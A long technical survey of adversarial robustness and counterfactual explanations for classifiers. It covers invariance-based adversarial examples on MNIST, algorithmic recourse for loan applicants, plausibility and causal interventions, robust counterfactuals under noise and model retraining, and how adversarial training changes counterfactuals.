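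A classifier can have this problem even if it does well on a test set. In another example, the task is to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates gets almost every test point right. But changing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

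Tramèr and colleagues tested whether such errors occur inside the regions that robust models cover, using MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it. One version changed as few pixels as possible (l0), and others changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 (l∞). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

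Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The l0 version succeeded for 55% of the digits, and the successful alterations changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. The l∞ versions succeeded for 21% at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Altering digits by hand raised these rates to 26% and 88%.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their model kept the correct test label for 87% of digits under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On the digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but people saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of those altered by hand, so a model that almost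 never changed its answer would be expected to agree with them about this often.

Other robust models had the same problem. The table gives the percentage of successful alterations for which each model agreed with people.

| Alteration | Undefended network | Adversarial training, l∞ 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 80 | 56 | 47 |
| l∞, 0.3 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| l∞, 0.4 | 51 | 16 | 8 |

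The adversarially trained network was built to resist only the changes in the middle row. The undefended network also did badly under l∞, so robust training explains only part of the problem. The percentages come from few images, because most of the program's l∞ alterations failed to change what people saw. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the same success rates of 55% and 21%, but most of its researchers also worked on the later paper, so the two are not independent tests.

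This excessive robustness doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy the pattern. The dataset's digits are centred and tidy, so it may contain nothing like the altered images. Training on rotated and shifted digits increased agreement with people, but for large l∞ limits these models still did worse than an undefended one.

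A better distance could in principle prevent both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. But with such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the closest example, so finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This also limits Wachter and colleagues' appeal to the right choice of distance, since a distance that fully tracked real changes of class would be just as hard to find.

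The certified regions for photographs are much smaller than those for digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of l2 size 19, whereas recent ImageNet certificates cover a distance of about 1. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, while the usual benchmark is 8/255. These examples give only upper bounds on ε*(x), and smaller changes might be enough to change the class of some images. They still suggest that missed changes of class will become a greater concern as certified distances grow.

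### Later tests

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried to train one network against both kinds of error. They tested it on unaltered MNIST digits, on adversarial examples with l∞ changes of up to 0.3, and on 100 digits from Tramèr and colleagues, altered by hand so that people saw a different digit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

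| Training | Unaltered | Adversarial examples | Real changes of digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial examples | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds together recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on real changes, but it somewhat reduced resistance to ordinary attacks. Accuracy on real changes was still lower than the ordinary network's. Training on one kind after the other worked less well.

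The training labels also had to come from people. Rauter and colleagues had ten people label 500 digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' program, because the program's own labels were often wrong. When they retrained the ordinary network with the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a related problem with certificates from random noise, using a classifier that tells whether a person in a photograph is smiling. With ordinary smoothing at high noise levels, certified accuracy was about 45%, but this came largely from faces that were not smiling. The overall figure did not show that the smoothed classifier was getting closer to always giving the same answer. The paper's alternative form of smoothing kept useful certificates for both answers over a wider range of noise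 levels.

### Loans without an agreed true label

Researchers can count errors in these experiments because people largely agree on which digit an image shows. Errors are harder to identify in loan decisions. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that describe the world, such as "this is a picture of a tennis ball", from those that determine what happens to someone. They argue that loan and bail decisions are of the second kind, and that there is no independent truth to check them against.

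Whether the flip at £45,000 is an error depends on how we define the true label. That applicant scores 40. If the true label is whether the applicant repays, and only people who score at least 42 do, lending is an error. If it is the judgement of a committee that approves everyone who scores at least 39, lending is correct. If it is the output of the bank's own rule, lending is correct by definition.

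The last option makes Freiesleben's distinction empty, because no flip could be an error. Every certificate would be exact, and an applicant could never contest a decision as mistaken. Browne and Swift are right that the bank's decision determines who gets a loan, but whether an applicant would repay it is a separate fact about the world, even though the bank never observes it for the people it refuses.

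In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) use a committee's judgement as the true label. In their scenario, a model scores the applications and human experts make the final decision, partly because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. A change that flips the model's output but not the experts' decision does not help the applicant. The paper defines non-adversarial recourse as a flip that is close to the original and correctly labelled, but not necessarily the nearest one.

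They tested three explanation methods and three attacks on data about law students, criminal defendants and two kinds of credit. A simulated committee stood in for the experts. It labelled each person by a majority vote of the five most similar people in data they had set aside, using only features they considered relevant. If the committee rejected a flip, they lengthened the change by 10% and tried again, up to five times. For the first bank's refused applicant and a true threshold of 42, the initial rise of £15,000 and the next of £16,500 fail, but £18,150 succeeds.

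DiCE, an explanation method, and PGD, an attack that searches for the worst error within a fixed distance, usually did best. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack often did better than Wachter's algorithm. The attacks usually made larger changes, which helps explain these results. A method that stops as soon as it crosses the model's boundary is more likely to stop before reaching the committee's boundary. Requiring a counterfactual to be the nearest flip, as Freiesleben does, can therefore make the counterfactual more likely to be an error.

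The choice of distance mattered little, and the accuracy of the model mattered more. Giving the features different weights made the flips slightly more acceptable to the committee, and on the law school data the differences were not statistically significant. When Leemann and colleagues trained models on data with a quarter of the labels reversed, more of the flips were errors. These results are evidence against Wachter and colleagues' view that distance determines whether a flip is an error or an explanation, but only for tabular data and one family of weighted distances. They also depend on a committee whose relevant features the researchers chose themselves.

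### Two extra pets

In Freiesleben's example of an attack on a lender, an applicant who was refused a loan gets it by claiming to have two more pets than she does. She probably doesn't have to prove this, and nothing about her has changed. If the refusal was right and pets have no bearing on repayment, the approval is an error, so the false application is an adversarial example.

The definition works less well if she lies about something relevant. Suppose the applicant, who earns £30,000 and has one loan, claims to earn £48,000. An honest applicant with that income would repay, so the bank's label is right for the input it received. By Freiesleben's definition this is not an adversarial example, yet the bank has lent to someone who will default. To count this as an error, we have to compare the decision with the person's true label rather than the form's. Even then, some deceptions cause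 no error. If the original refusal was a mistake, the applicant who invents two pets gets a loan that she will repay.

The same flip can also be an explanation. If the bank tells the applicant that two more pets would have changed its decision, she learns that the score depends on something irrelevant and has a reason to contest the decision. A proof that changing the number of pets alone cannot alter the decision would show both that lying only about pets cannot work and that no counterfactual explanation can cite pets alone.

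## From the nearest flip to advice a person can follow

The applicant who invents two pets needs her flip to work once, on the day she applies. Someone who follows a bank's advice may need a year or more to earn the extra money and reapply. They may find the advice impossible to follow, or following it may change other things about them. They may also end up just short of the target, or find that the bank has replaced its model.

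### What a person can change

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish plausibility from feasibility. A counterfactual is plausible if such an input could exist, and an action is feasible if the person can carry it out. For example, someone just like the applicant but with a higher credit score may well exist, but nobody can raise their own credit score directly.

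To give advice a person can follow, we can sort features into three kinds. Race is immutable, so anything that would affect it, such as birthplace, must also stay fixed. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it changes only through other changes, such as higher savings. A bank balance is actionable. Whether a person can take an action may also depend on other facts. For example, someone on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit.

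An exact solver can handle such rules as extra constraints, but plausibility requires a model of the data. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, estimates the density of examples with the desired label across the input space and requires a counterfactual to lie where that density is above a threshold. If the estimate is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, convex constraints can approximate this requirement, which keeps the search fast for many standard classifiers.

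Suppose the second bank's accepted applicants form one round cluster centred on an income of £40,000 and four years in the job, and the threshold admits everything within an l2 distance of 1 from the centre. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual, £32,000 and 2.6 years, is 1.61 from the centre, so the constraint excludes it. The nearest plausible one is about £34,500 and 3.2 years. It is 2.61 from the applicant, compared with 2 for the excluded counterfactual, and its score of 3 is some way past the boundary.

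A certificate over all inputs can greatly understate the distance to the nearest permitted flip, as the first bank's certificate of 2.5 did when the true distance was 10. With more features, the gap can be much larger. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and an applicant who is 10 points short can change only one of them. The l2 radius over all inputs is 1, but the applicant has to change that feature by 10. Under l∞ the radius is 0.1, which is a hundred times too small. If the applicant can't change any feature with a nonzero weight, no advice will help, but the certificate stays the same. To give a useful lower bound, the verifier has to be restricted to the changes the applicant can make.

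### Plausibility can make an easy problem hard

For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, it is easy to find the fewest changes that flip the label. An algorithm can rank the features by how much changing each would help, then change them in that order until the label flips. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility test, even when the test is just another linear classifier.

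The proof uses the two classifiers to set a lower and an upper limit on a sum. Suppose an applicant has four features, all "no", with weights of 3, 5, 8 and 11. One classifier approves the applicant if the weights of the "yes" features add up to at least 15, and the other, which tests plausibility, accepts totals of at most 15. A plausible flip therefore requires weights that add up to exactly 15, and no combination of these four does. If both limits were 14, changing the first and last features to "yes" would work. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete, and a method that always found plausible flips quickly would also solve this problem quickly.

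Decision trees avoid this difficulty if the plausibility test is also a tree. Attaching a copy of the test to every leaf of the classifier gives a single tree that checks both conditions. A classifier with 100 leaves and a test with 50 become one tree with at most 5,000 leaves. Amir and colleagues show that one cannot combine a linear classifier with a linear test in this way unless P = NP.

The hardness result concerns the worst case and depends on the type of data. The hard cases need weights with many digits, because with small whole numbers one can tabulate every reachable total. If the features are continuous and the distance is l1 or l2, both tests are linear inequalities and the problem is easy. For categorical data, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* suggests that it may be reasonable to settle for a counterfactual with good properties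 rather than the best one.

### Actions have side effects

The nearest counterfactual describes where the applicant has to end up, but not how to get there. Suppose the second bank's refused applicant can raise their income through a training scheme at work, and every £10,000 it adds keeps them in the job for another 0.8 years. Income has a weight of 3 and years a weight of 4, so raising income by a × £10,000 raises the score by 3a + 4 × 0.8a = 6.2a. The applicant is 10 points short and needs a = 10/6.2 ≈ 1.61, or about £16,100 more income.

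The features then change by 1.61 and 1.29, an l2 distance of 2.07, which is consistent with the robustness radius of 2. The action itself is smaller than 2 because the applicant worked only on income, and the extra time in the job followed from that. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which bounds the total change in the features rather than the size of the action.

| What the applicant does | Size of the action | Shift in the features |
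|---|---|---|
| Changes income and years separately, no side effects | 2 | 2 |
| Raises income while years stay fixed | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Raises income, and years follow | 1.61 | 2.07 |
| Raises income, years follow, and adds more years directly | 1.36 | 2.00 |

If we know the side effects, we can convert the certificate into a lower limit on the size of an action that flips the decision. In this example, the side effects magnify an action by a factor of at most 1.48, so no action smaller than 2/1.48 ≈ 1.35 can flip the decision. The last row of the table comes very close to this limit.

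A certificate that covers only a restricted permitted set of changes can mislead. Suppose a verifier holds years fixed because the applicant cannot change them directly, and correctly proves that no rise in income below £33,300 will get the applicant the loan. In reality, a rise of £16,100 is enough, because years do not stay fixed. This is why Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change from features that can change but that a person cannot change directly.

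Side effects can also cancel the benefit of the advice, as they did for the first bank's applicant who had to borrow to pay for a course. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a team that wants a better rice harvest is told that a higher field would help. The higher field is also colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

They therefore treat an action as an intervention, a change within a causal model of the features. Someone who changes only the features that differ in the nearest counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to reach it only if those features affect no others. The intervention that takes the least effort never takes more than the one based on the nearest counterfactual, provided the person can carry out both, because the search for interventions considers both.

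In Karimi and colleagues' main example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in the account. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these are enough for approval. The raise takes about half as much effort by the paper's measure, which divides each change by the feature's range. In plain dollars, the raise is the larger change.

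They also used German credit data to compare recommendations for 50 people whom a model had classified as credit risks. Acting on the nearest counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the best interventions for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The intervention that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

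These savings are only as reliable as the causal model. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which and estimated the strength of the effects with linear regression. If each £10,000 actually adds 0.4 years instead of 0.8, the second bank's applicant will still be 2.6 points short after raising their income by £16,100. Raising it by £33,300 is about twice the increase, but it works whether the effect is 0.8, 0.4 or zero because it doesn't rely on the side effect. Nobody seems to have established how hard it is to compute the best causal advice. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* calls this gap alarming.

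### The price of a margin

The margin of a counterfactual is the robustness radius at the counterfactual itself, so someone aiming for it can miss by less than that distance and still get the new label. With continuous features and a distance given by a norm, a counterfactual with margin ρ is at least r(x) + ρ from x.

To see why, let y be a flip of x with margin ρ. Every input closer to y than ρ has the same label as y. Start at y and move straight towards x, stopping after a distance s that is slightly less than ρ. The point z that we reach still has y's label, so it is also a flip of x and must be at least r(x) away from x. Because x, z and y lie on one line,

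d(x, y) = d(x, z) + s ≥ r(x) + s.

Since s can be as close to ρ as we like, d(x, y) is at least r(x) + ρ.

A nearest counterfactual is exactly r(x) away, so its margin must be 0, and an arbitrarily small shortfall in the wrong direction can undo it. The bound also applies to certificates. If a verifier has proved that no flip lies within 2 of the applicant, then advice with a margin of 0.5 must ask for a change of at least 2.5.

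For a linear classifier, moving further in the direction that led to the boundary can reach this bound. The second bank's refused applicant reaches the boundary at (3.2, 2.6), after a distance of 2. Another 0.5 in the same direction leads to (3.5, 3.0), or £35,000 and three years in the job, for a total distance of 2.5. The score there is 2.5 and the length of the weights is 5, so the margin is 2.5/5 = 0.5.

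With other classifiers, a margin may require a larger change or be impossible. The earlier classifier that gives label B only between 0.1 and 0.2 has no counterfactual with a margin above 0.05. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show that there may be no robust advice for anyone, even if everyone has some way to flip their decision. But everyone has robust advice if all features can change, their effects on each other are linear, and at least one possible person is accepted with the required margin. Everyone can then aim to match that person's features.

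The bound can fail when features change in fixed steps. If a bank counts whole years in the job and approves anyone with at least three, the nearest counterfactual for an applicant with two years is to have three. That counterfactual is only 1 away, but it still has a margin of 1 because an applicant with three years is one step from refusal.

### Falling slightly short

*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who learns that a raise of $200 would secure a loan, gets $199, and is refused again. For people in five datasets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues generated the advice that required the least change, then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest disturbance to a person's starting features that made the advice fail. Disturbances of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were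 enough.

An unmodified robustness verifier can check whether a counterfactual x' has a large enough margin. Given x' instead of x, it checks whether any input within ε of x' has a different label from x'. If none does, the margin is at least ε. An incomplete verifier is often good enough, because if it cannot certify x', one can choose a counterfactual further from the boundary.

For a linear classifier, one can build in the margin from the start. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that advice still works under every disturbance up to ε exactly when it would work for a stricter classifier, whose threshold is higher by ε times the dual norm of the weights. For the second bank and ε = 0.5, the threshold rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and the nearest counterfactual for the stricter rule is again £35,000 and three years. Any method for finding nearest counterfactuals can therefore find robust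 ones when applied to the stricter classifier.

Side effects make the action easier, but they also magnify errors, so this margin has to be larger. If a disturbance to the applicant's starting income also carries over to their time in the job, as in the training scheme, the dual norm is 7.38 instead of 5, and the applicant has to raise their income by £22,100 instead of £16,100.

For neural networks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use gradient ascent to search for the worst disturbance, but the search may miss it. Their advice held up against disturbances of up to a hundredth of a standard deviation, but some of it failed at a tenth or more. For age in the Adult data, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 16 months, which is not a large error.

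*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that can provide a guarantee. The method keeps a list of disturbances, which is nearly empty at first. It finds the nearest input that keeps the new label under every disturbance on the list, then finds the worst disturbance for that input. If this disturbance changes the label, the method adds it to the list and repeats both steps.

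For the second bank, the first problem gives (3.2, 2.6). The worst disturbance of size 0.5, (−0.3, −0.4), leads to a refusal, so it goes on the list. The next answer is (3.5, 3.0). No disturbance of that size can undo it, so the search ends.

Liao and colleagues apply this to classifiers that model each class as a normal distribution with correlations between features. The decision boundary is curved, so they divide the problem into pieces with linear bounds and pass it to a mixed-integer solver, which can prove that its answer is the best for that formulation. Their distance measure accounts for the correlations, but they do not treat these as the effects of real actions.

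### Random errors instead of the worst case

A guarantee against every disturbance may be stricter than a person needs. Guyomard and colleagues instead limit the invalidation rate, the probability that a random disturbance undoes the counterfactual. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the nearest counterfactual has an invalidation rate of 50%, however small the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second bank's counterfactual at distance 2.5 has a rate of 16%, and reducing this to 5% requires a distance of 2.82.

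An earlier method, PROBE, stops when its estimate of the rate is below the user's target, but the true rate may still be higher. Guyomard and colleagues' method, CROCO, uses an upper bound instead. If a model refuses whenever its predicted probability of approval is at most 0.5, every refusal has a predicted probability of refusal of at least 0.5. The invalidation rate can therefore be no more than twice the average predicted probability of refusal. With 500 random disturbances, CROCO guarantees with a probability of at least 99.9% that

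invalidation rate ≤ 0.2 + 2 × (average predicted probability of refusal in the sample).

With these settings the bound cannot fall below 20%, even if the model is certain about every sample. Lowering this minimum to 2% with the same confidence takes 50,000 samples. CROCO needs the bound because a gradient search can minimise it, but once the search is over, it is better to draw new disturbances and count the failures. If none of 500 new disturbances leads to a refusal, the true failure rate is below 1.4% with 99.9% confidence.

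Counterfactuals can be more fragile than the inputs they start from. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) added noise to heart recordings and to the counterfactuals that four methods had produced from them. For all four methods, the original recordings kept their labels more often than the counterfactuals did. At a noise level of 0.4, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods kept their labels, compared with more than 65% of the originals. The counterfactuals were also more robust for some starting labels than for others, so some people would get more reliable advice than others.

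Errors in the starting data can also change the advice, because the nearest counterfactual may jump to a distant part of the boundary. If the bank records an applicant's features with an error of up to ε, the counterfactual moves by at most 2ε + 2r(x), according to *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*. Two applicants with almost the same finances could therefore get very different advice. The paper finds evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more stable than nearest ones.

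### When the bank retrains its model

To check whether advice would still work under a new model, a verifier has to hold the counterfactual fixed and vary the classifier's parameters. Suppose the second bank's two weights and its threshold may each change by up to η. The score at (3.5, 3.0) then falls by at most η(3.5 + 3.0 + 1) = 7.5η. The score is 2.5, so the applicant still gets the loan if η is at most 0.33. The nearest counterfactual has a score of 0, so for any η above 0, some allowed change would get the applicant rejected. If η is 0.1, the nearest counterfactual that is certain to still work is 2.14 away from the applicant instead of 2.

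A verifier can start with a range for every weight in a neural network and calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer, using the same interval method that bounds the effect of perturbed inputs. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues published RNCE, which uses intervals to certify that a counterfactual keeps its label for every set of parameters within a stated distance of the current ones. Marzari and colleagues proved in the same year that finding the nearest such counterfactual for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

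Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested RNCE and other methods against model changes that their guarantees do not cover. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for people with unfavourable predictions. They made 200 altered versions of each network in eight ways, such as retraining it on resampled data, starting from new random weights, using a different architecture, or slightly changing its parameters.

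The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that kept their label, averaged over all the altered networks, for medical data and for home-loan applications (HELOC). The distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| Method | What it guarantees | Breast cancer: kept label, distance | HELOC: kept label, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | nothing | 68%, 1.16 | 52%, 0.44 |
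| APΔS | most small random parameter changes | 59%, 0.69 | 95%, 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | most models from a chosen distribution | 97%, 1.86 | 98%, 0.92 |
| RNCE | all small parameter changes | 99%, 1.57 | 99%, 0.95 |
| RobX, strict setting | no formal certificate in this test | 100%, 2.62 | 100%, 1.37 |

About half of the credit counterfactuals from Wachter's algorithm would therefore fail after a change of model. Nearly all of RNCE's survived, but they required people to change more than twice as much. RobX, which moves each counterfactual towards a training example where the model's output is stable under noise, required about three times as much change.

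RNCE's certificate does not explain most of this success, because it covered changes of only up to 0.005 in each parameter. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained networks on the breast cancer data from new random weights, the largest parameter change was between 0.62 and 0.71, more than a hundred times as much. They conclude that RNCE's high survival rate depends on how they retrained the networks, and that retraining them differently could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

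APΔS tests each counterfactual on 1,378 networks with random parameter changes. If all of them give it the desired class, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of such networks would. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after small parameter changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new random weights, which is outside the guaranteed range.

Widening the range to include networks retrained from new random weights does not solve the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba gave APΔS a range this wide, it found no counterfactual in any of 30 attempts. Two networks can make almost the same predictions with very different parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights but none of the outputs. A range that includes every retrained network will therefore also include many networks that make poor predictions,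 and the advice has to work for those as well.

BetaRCE avoids this by describing future models through examples instead of parameter ranges. In the benchmark, it trained 32 networks on resampled data and accepted a counterfactual only if their outputs gave 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks would give the new label. By a standard calculation, agreement among all 32 is just enough, since it puts the true share above 91% at that confidence level. At least 91% of its counterfactuals remained valid in every combination of dataset and type of model change. The guarantee covers retraining only if the bank's next model resembles the 32 networks.

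Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, combine this idea with plausibility. They train a generative model to learn which inputs are typical at each level of agreement among many classifiers. A user can ask for a typical input at a level of, say, 90%, and raise the level later without retraining. The method does not formally guarantee that the current classifier will give the new label, so the user still has to check each result. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, offer probabilistic guarantees by requiring a prediction that is confident and varies little under the model's uncertainty.

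The bank could also promise to approve anyone who follows its advice, even if its model would reject them by then. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this can hurt both sides. If an applicant saves the required amount but has their working hours cut in the meantime, they may no longer be able to repay, and the promised loan could bankrupt them. The objection is weaker if the applicant's circumstances are as expected and only the model has changed. The promise then protects the applicant against any new model, including those no certificate covers, and the bank bears the risk instead of asking the applicant for a larger change.

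## How robust training changes counterfactuals

The methods for giving better advice take the classifier as fixed and look for a better counterfactual. Training the classifier differently can also change which inputs are counterfactuals. Adversarial training, which security researchers use to defend against attacks, does this.

### A larger radius on the training data

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within a distance ε of each example:

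minimise, over the weights, the average of max { loss(x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Each training step attacks the current network to approximate the worst δ, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked input the original label y. If training fully succeeds at x, every input within ε of x has the label y, so r(x) is at least ε. Training does not certify this radius, because the attack may miss the worst δ. New inputs may also have smaller radii than the training examples.

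Suppose a fourth bank's past borrowers fall into two groups. Those who repaid had £2,000 more in savings than the average applicant and spent 0.1 minutes longer on the application form. Those who defaulted had £2,000 less and spent 0.1 minutes less. The bank measures savings in thousands of pounds and time in minutes, both relative to the average, and lends if the score is at least 0. Two rules then classify every borrower correctly.

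| Score | Defaulter's score | l2 radius | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings + 20 × minutes | −4 | 0.2 | £10 more and 12 more seconds |
| savings | −2 | 2 | £2,000 more |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either rule. But an l2 attack with ε = 1 can raise the defaulter's score from −4 to 16 under the rule that uses form time, and only from −2 to −1 under the savings rule. Adversarial training therefore favours the savings rule. Under that rule, the defaulter's nearest counterfactual is ten times as far away and involves a change in savings instead of form time.

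We should therefore expect adversarial training to move counterfactuals further away and to make the remaining changes more meaningful. The second effect is less certain, because adversarial training favours features that differ a lot between the classes under the chosen norm, whether or not they matter. If repayers had also owned four more pets than defaulters, the number of pets could stay in the rule. And if ε is larger than the distance at which the true label changes, adversarial training fits the classifier to wrong labels.

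### What flips look like on a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) gave early evidence on whether counterfactual changes are meaningful. They searched within a fixed l2 distance of the original image for the image that the network assigned to a chosen class with the highest confidence, rather than for the nearest image that changed the prediction. The search changed pixels directly, without a generative model. On an ordinary network, confidence rose immediately and the change looked like noise. On adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, the same kind of search produced pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

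These features already appeared at an l2 distance of 1, so Augustin and colleagues question whether training should enforce robustness beyond that distance. Their own method, RATIO, also trains the network to have low confidence on unrelated images and everything near them. An ordinary network classified 96.2% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack at an l2 distance of 0.5. The corresponding figures were 90.8% and 70.4% with adversarial training, and 93.5% and 70.5% with RATIO. Augustin and colleagues judged the counterfactuals by looking at them, so other people might not see the same features.

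*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) tested this with human raters. Each rater saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Small changes designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on the answers. The study also used robust networks, trained to resist changes of l2 size 3, to find changes of size 30. With these, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. This shows that people stopped seeing the original category, but not that they saw the one the network chose.

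Researchers can also use other classifiers to evaluate counterfactuals. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) generated counterfactuals for seven classifiers, one of them robust, and tested whether independent classifiers also assigned the images to the target class. Only the counterfactuals generated for the robust classifier usually passed this test, about 70% of the time.

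The evidence for tabular data is more mixed. In a bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) trained small networks on MNIST digits and the tabular California Housing dataset. One counterfactual search stopped just past the decision boundary, and another continued towards the inputs that the network treated as most typical of the new class. Senthilkumar measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest real examples of the new class, so lower values in the table are better.

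| Training | Digits: at the boundary, beyond it | Housing: at the boundary, beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.437, 0.390 | 1.67, 2.36 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.416, 0.262 | 1.39, 2.63 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.411, 0.236 | 1.22, 2.88 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.412, 0.221 | 1.20, 2.76 |

For digits, robust training made counterfactuals more plausible both at the decision boundary and beyond it, with most of the gain beyond it. For housing, it made them more plausible at the boundary but less plausible beyond it. The strongest training also cut accuracy on unaltered data from 85.7% to 77.1% for housing, but only from 98.1% to 96.9% for digits. Senthilkumar suggests that a small change can make a table row describe something quite different, while leaving an image's content intact. If so, some of the altered housing rows used in training had the wrong label.

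### Filtering the attack instead

Retraining is no help to someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use, because it produces a different classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and filter the attack through a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Their method, ACE, minimises

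loss(F(x'), target) + λ d(x', x),

where F adds some noise to the image and lets the diffusion model remove it. This also removes the fine patterns that usually fool a network, so the attack has to find changes that survive, such as a different mouth. ACE then identifies the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the original image.

On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, ACE changed the classifier's smile prediction in 99.9% of cases, and a face-recognition network still identified the same person 99.9% of the time. ACE succeeded less often on ImageNet, where it changed the label between zebras and sorrel horses in 47% of cases with l1 distance and 81% with l2.

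Jeanneret and colleagues then used the counterfactuals to predict the classifier's mistakes. The images suggested that the classifier associated frowning with age, and high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. The researchers photographed one person before and after frowning, and the label changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not. These tests involved very few people.

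ACE restricts the permitted set but doesn't change the classifier's own radius, so an attacker can still use the closer, noisy flips. The diffusion model also supplies much of the realism, so a convincing smile in the output doesn't show that the classifier has learned what a smile looks like. The earlier *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) steers the diffusion process with a second, robust classifier, which may also supply some of the meaning. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does without the second classifier and confines the attack to the region that matters most for the change.

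### Training on counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training* (January 2026) builds the search for counterfactuals into training. In each round, it takes some of the training examples and searches for counterfactuals in a randomly chosen other class. It uses the results in two ways:

- It trains the network to give real examples of the new class a higher score for that class than the finished counterfactuals get. This discourages flips that resemble no real example.
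- It takes intermediate points of the search, where no feature has yet changed by more than ε, and trains the network to give them the original label. These serve as adversarial examples at almost no extra cost.

The method ignores differences in features that people cannot change, such as age, when it compares counterfactuals with real examples. The network should then learn to rely more on the other features. The paper proves this for linear classifiers under certain assumptions about the data.

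The table compares the method with ordinary training on the five non-synthetic datasets. Cost is the l1 distance and success rate is the share of searches that reached the new class, both measured with some features held fixed.

| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Success rate: ordinary, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 99%, 70% |
| California Housing | −11% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
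| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100%, 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100%, 97% |
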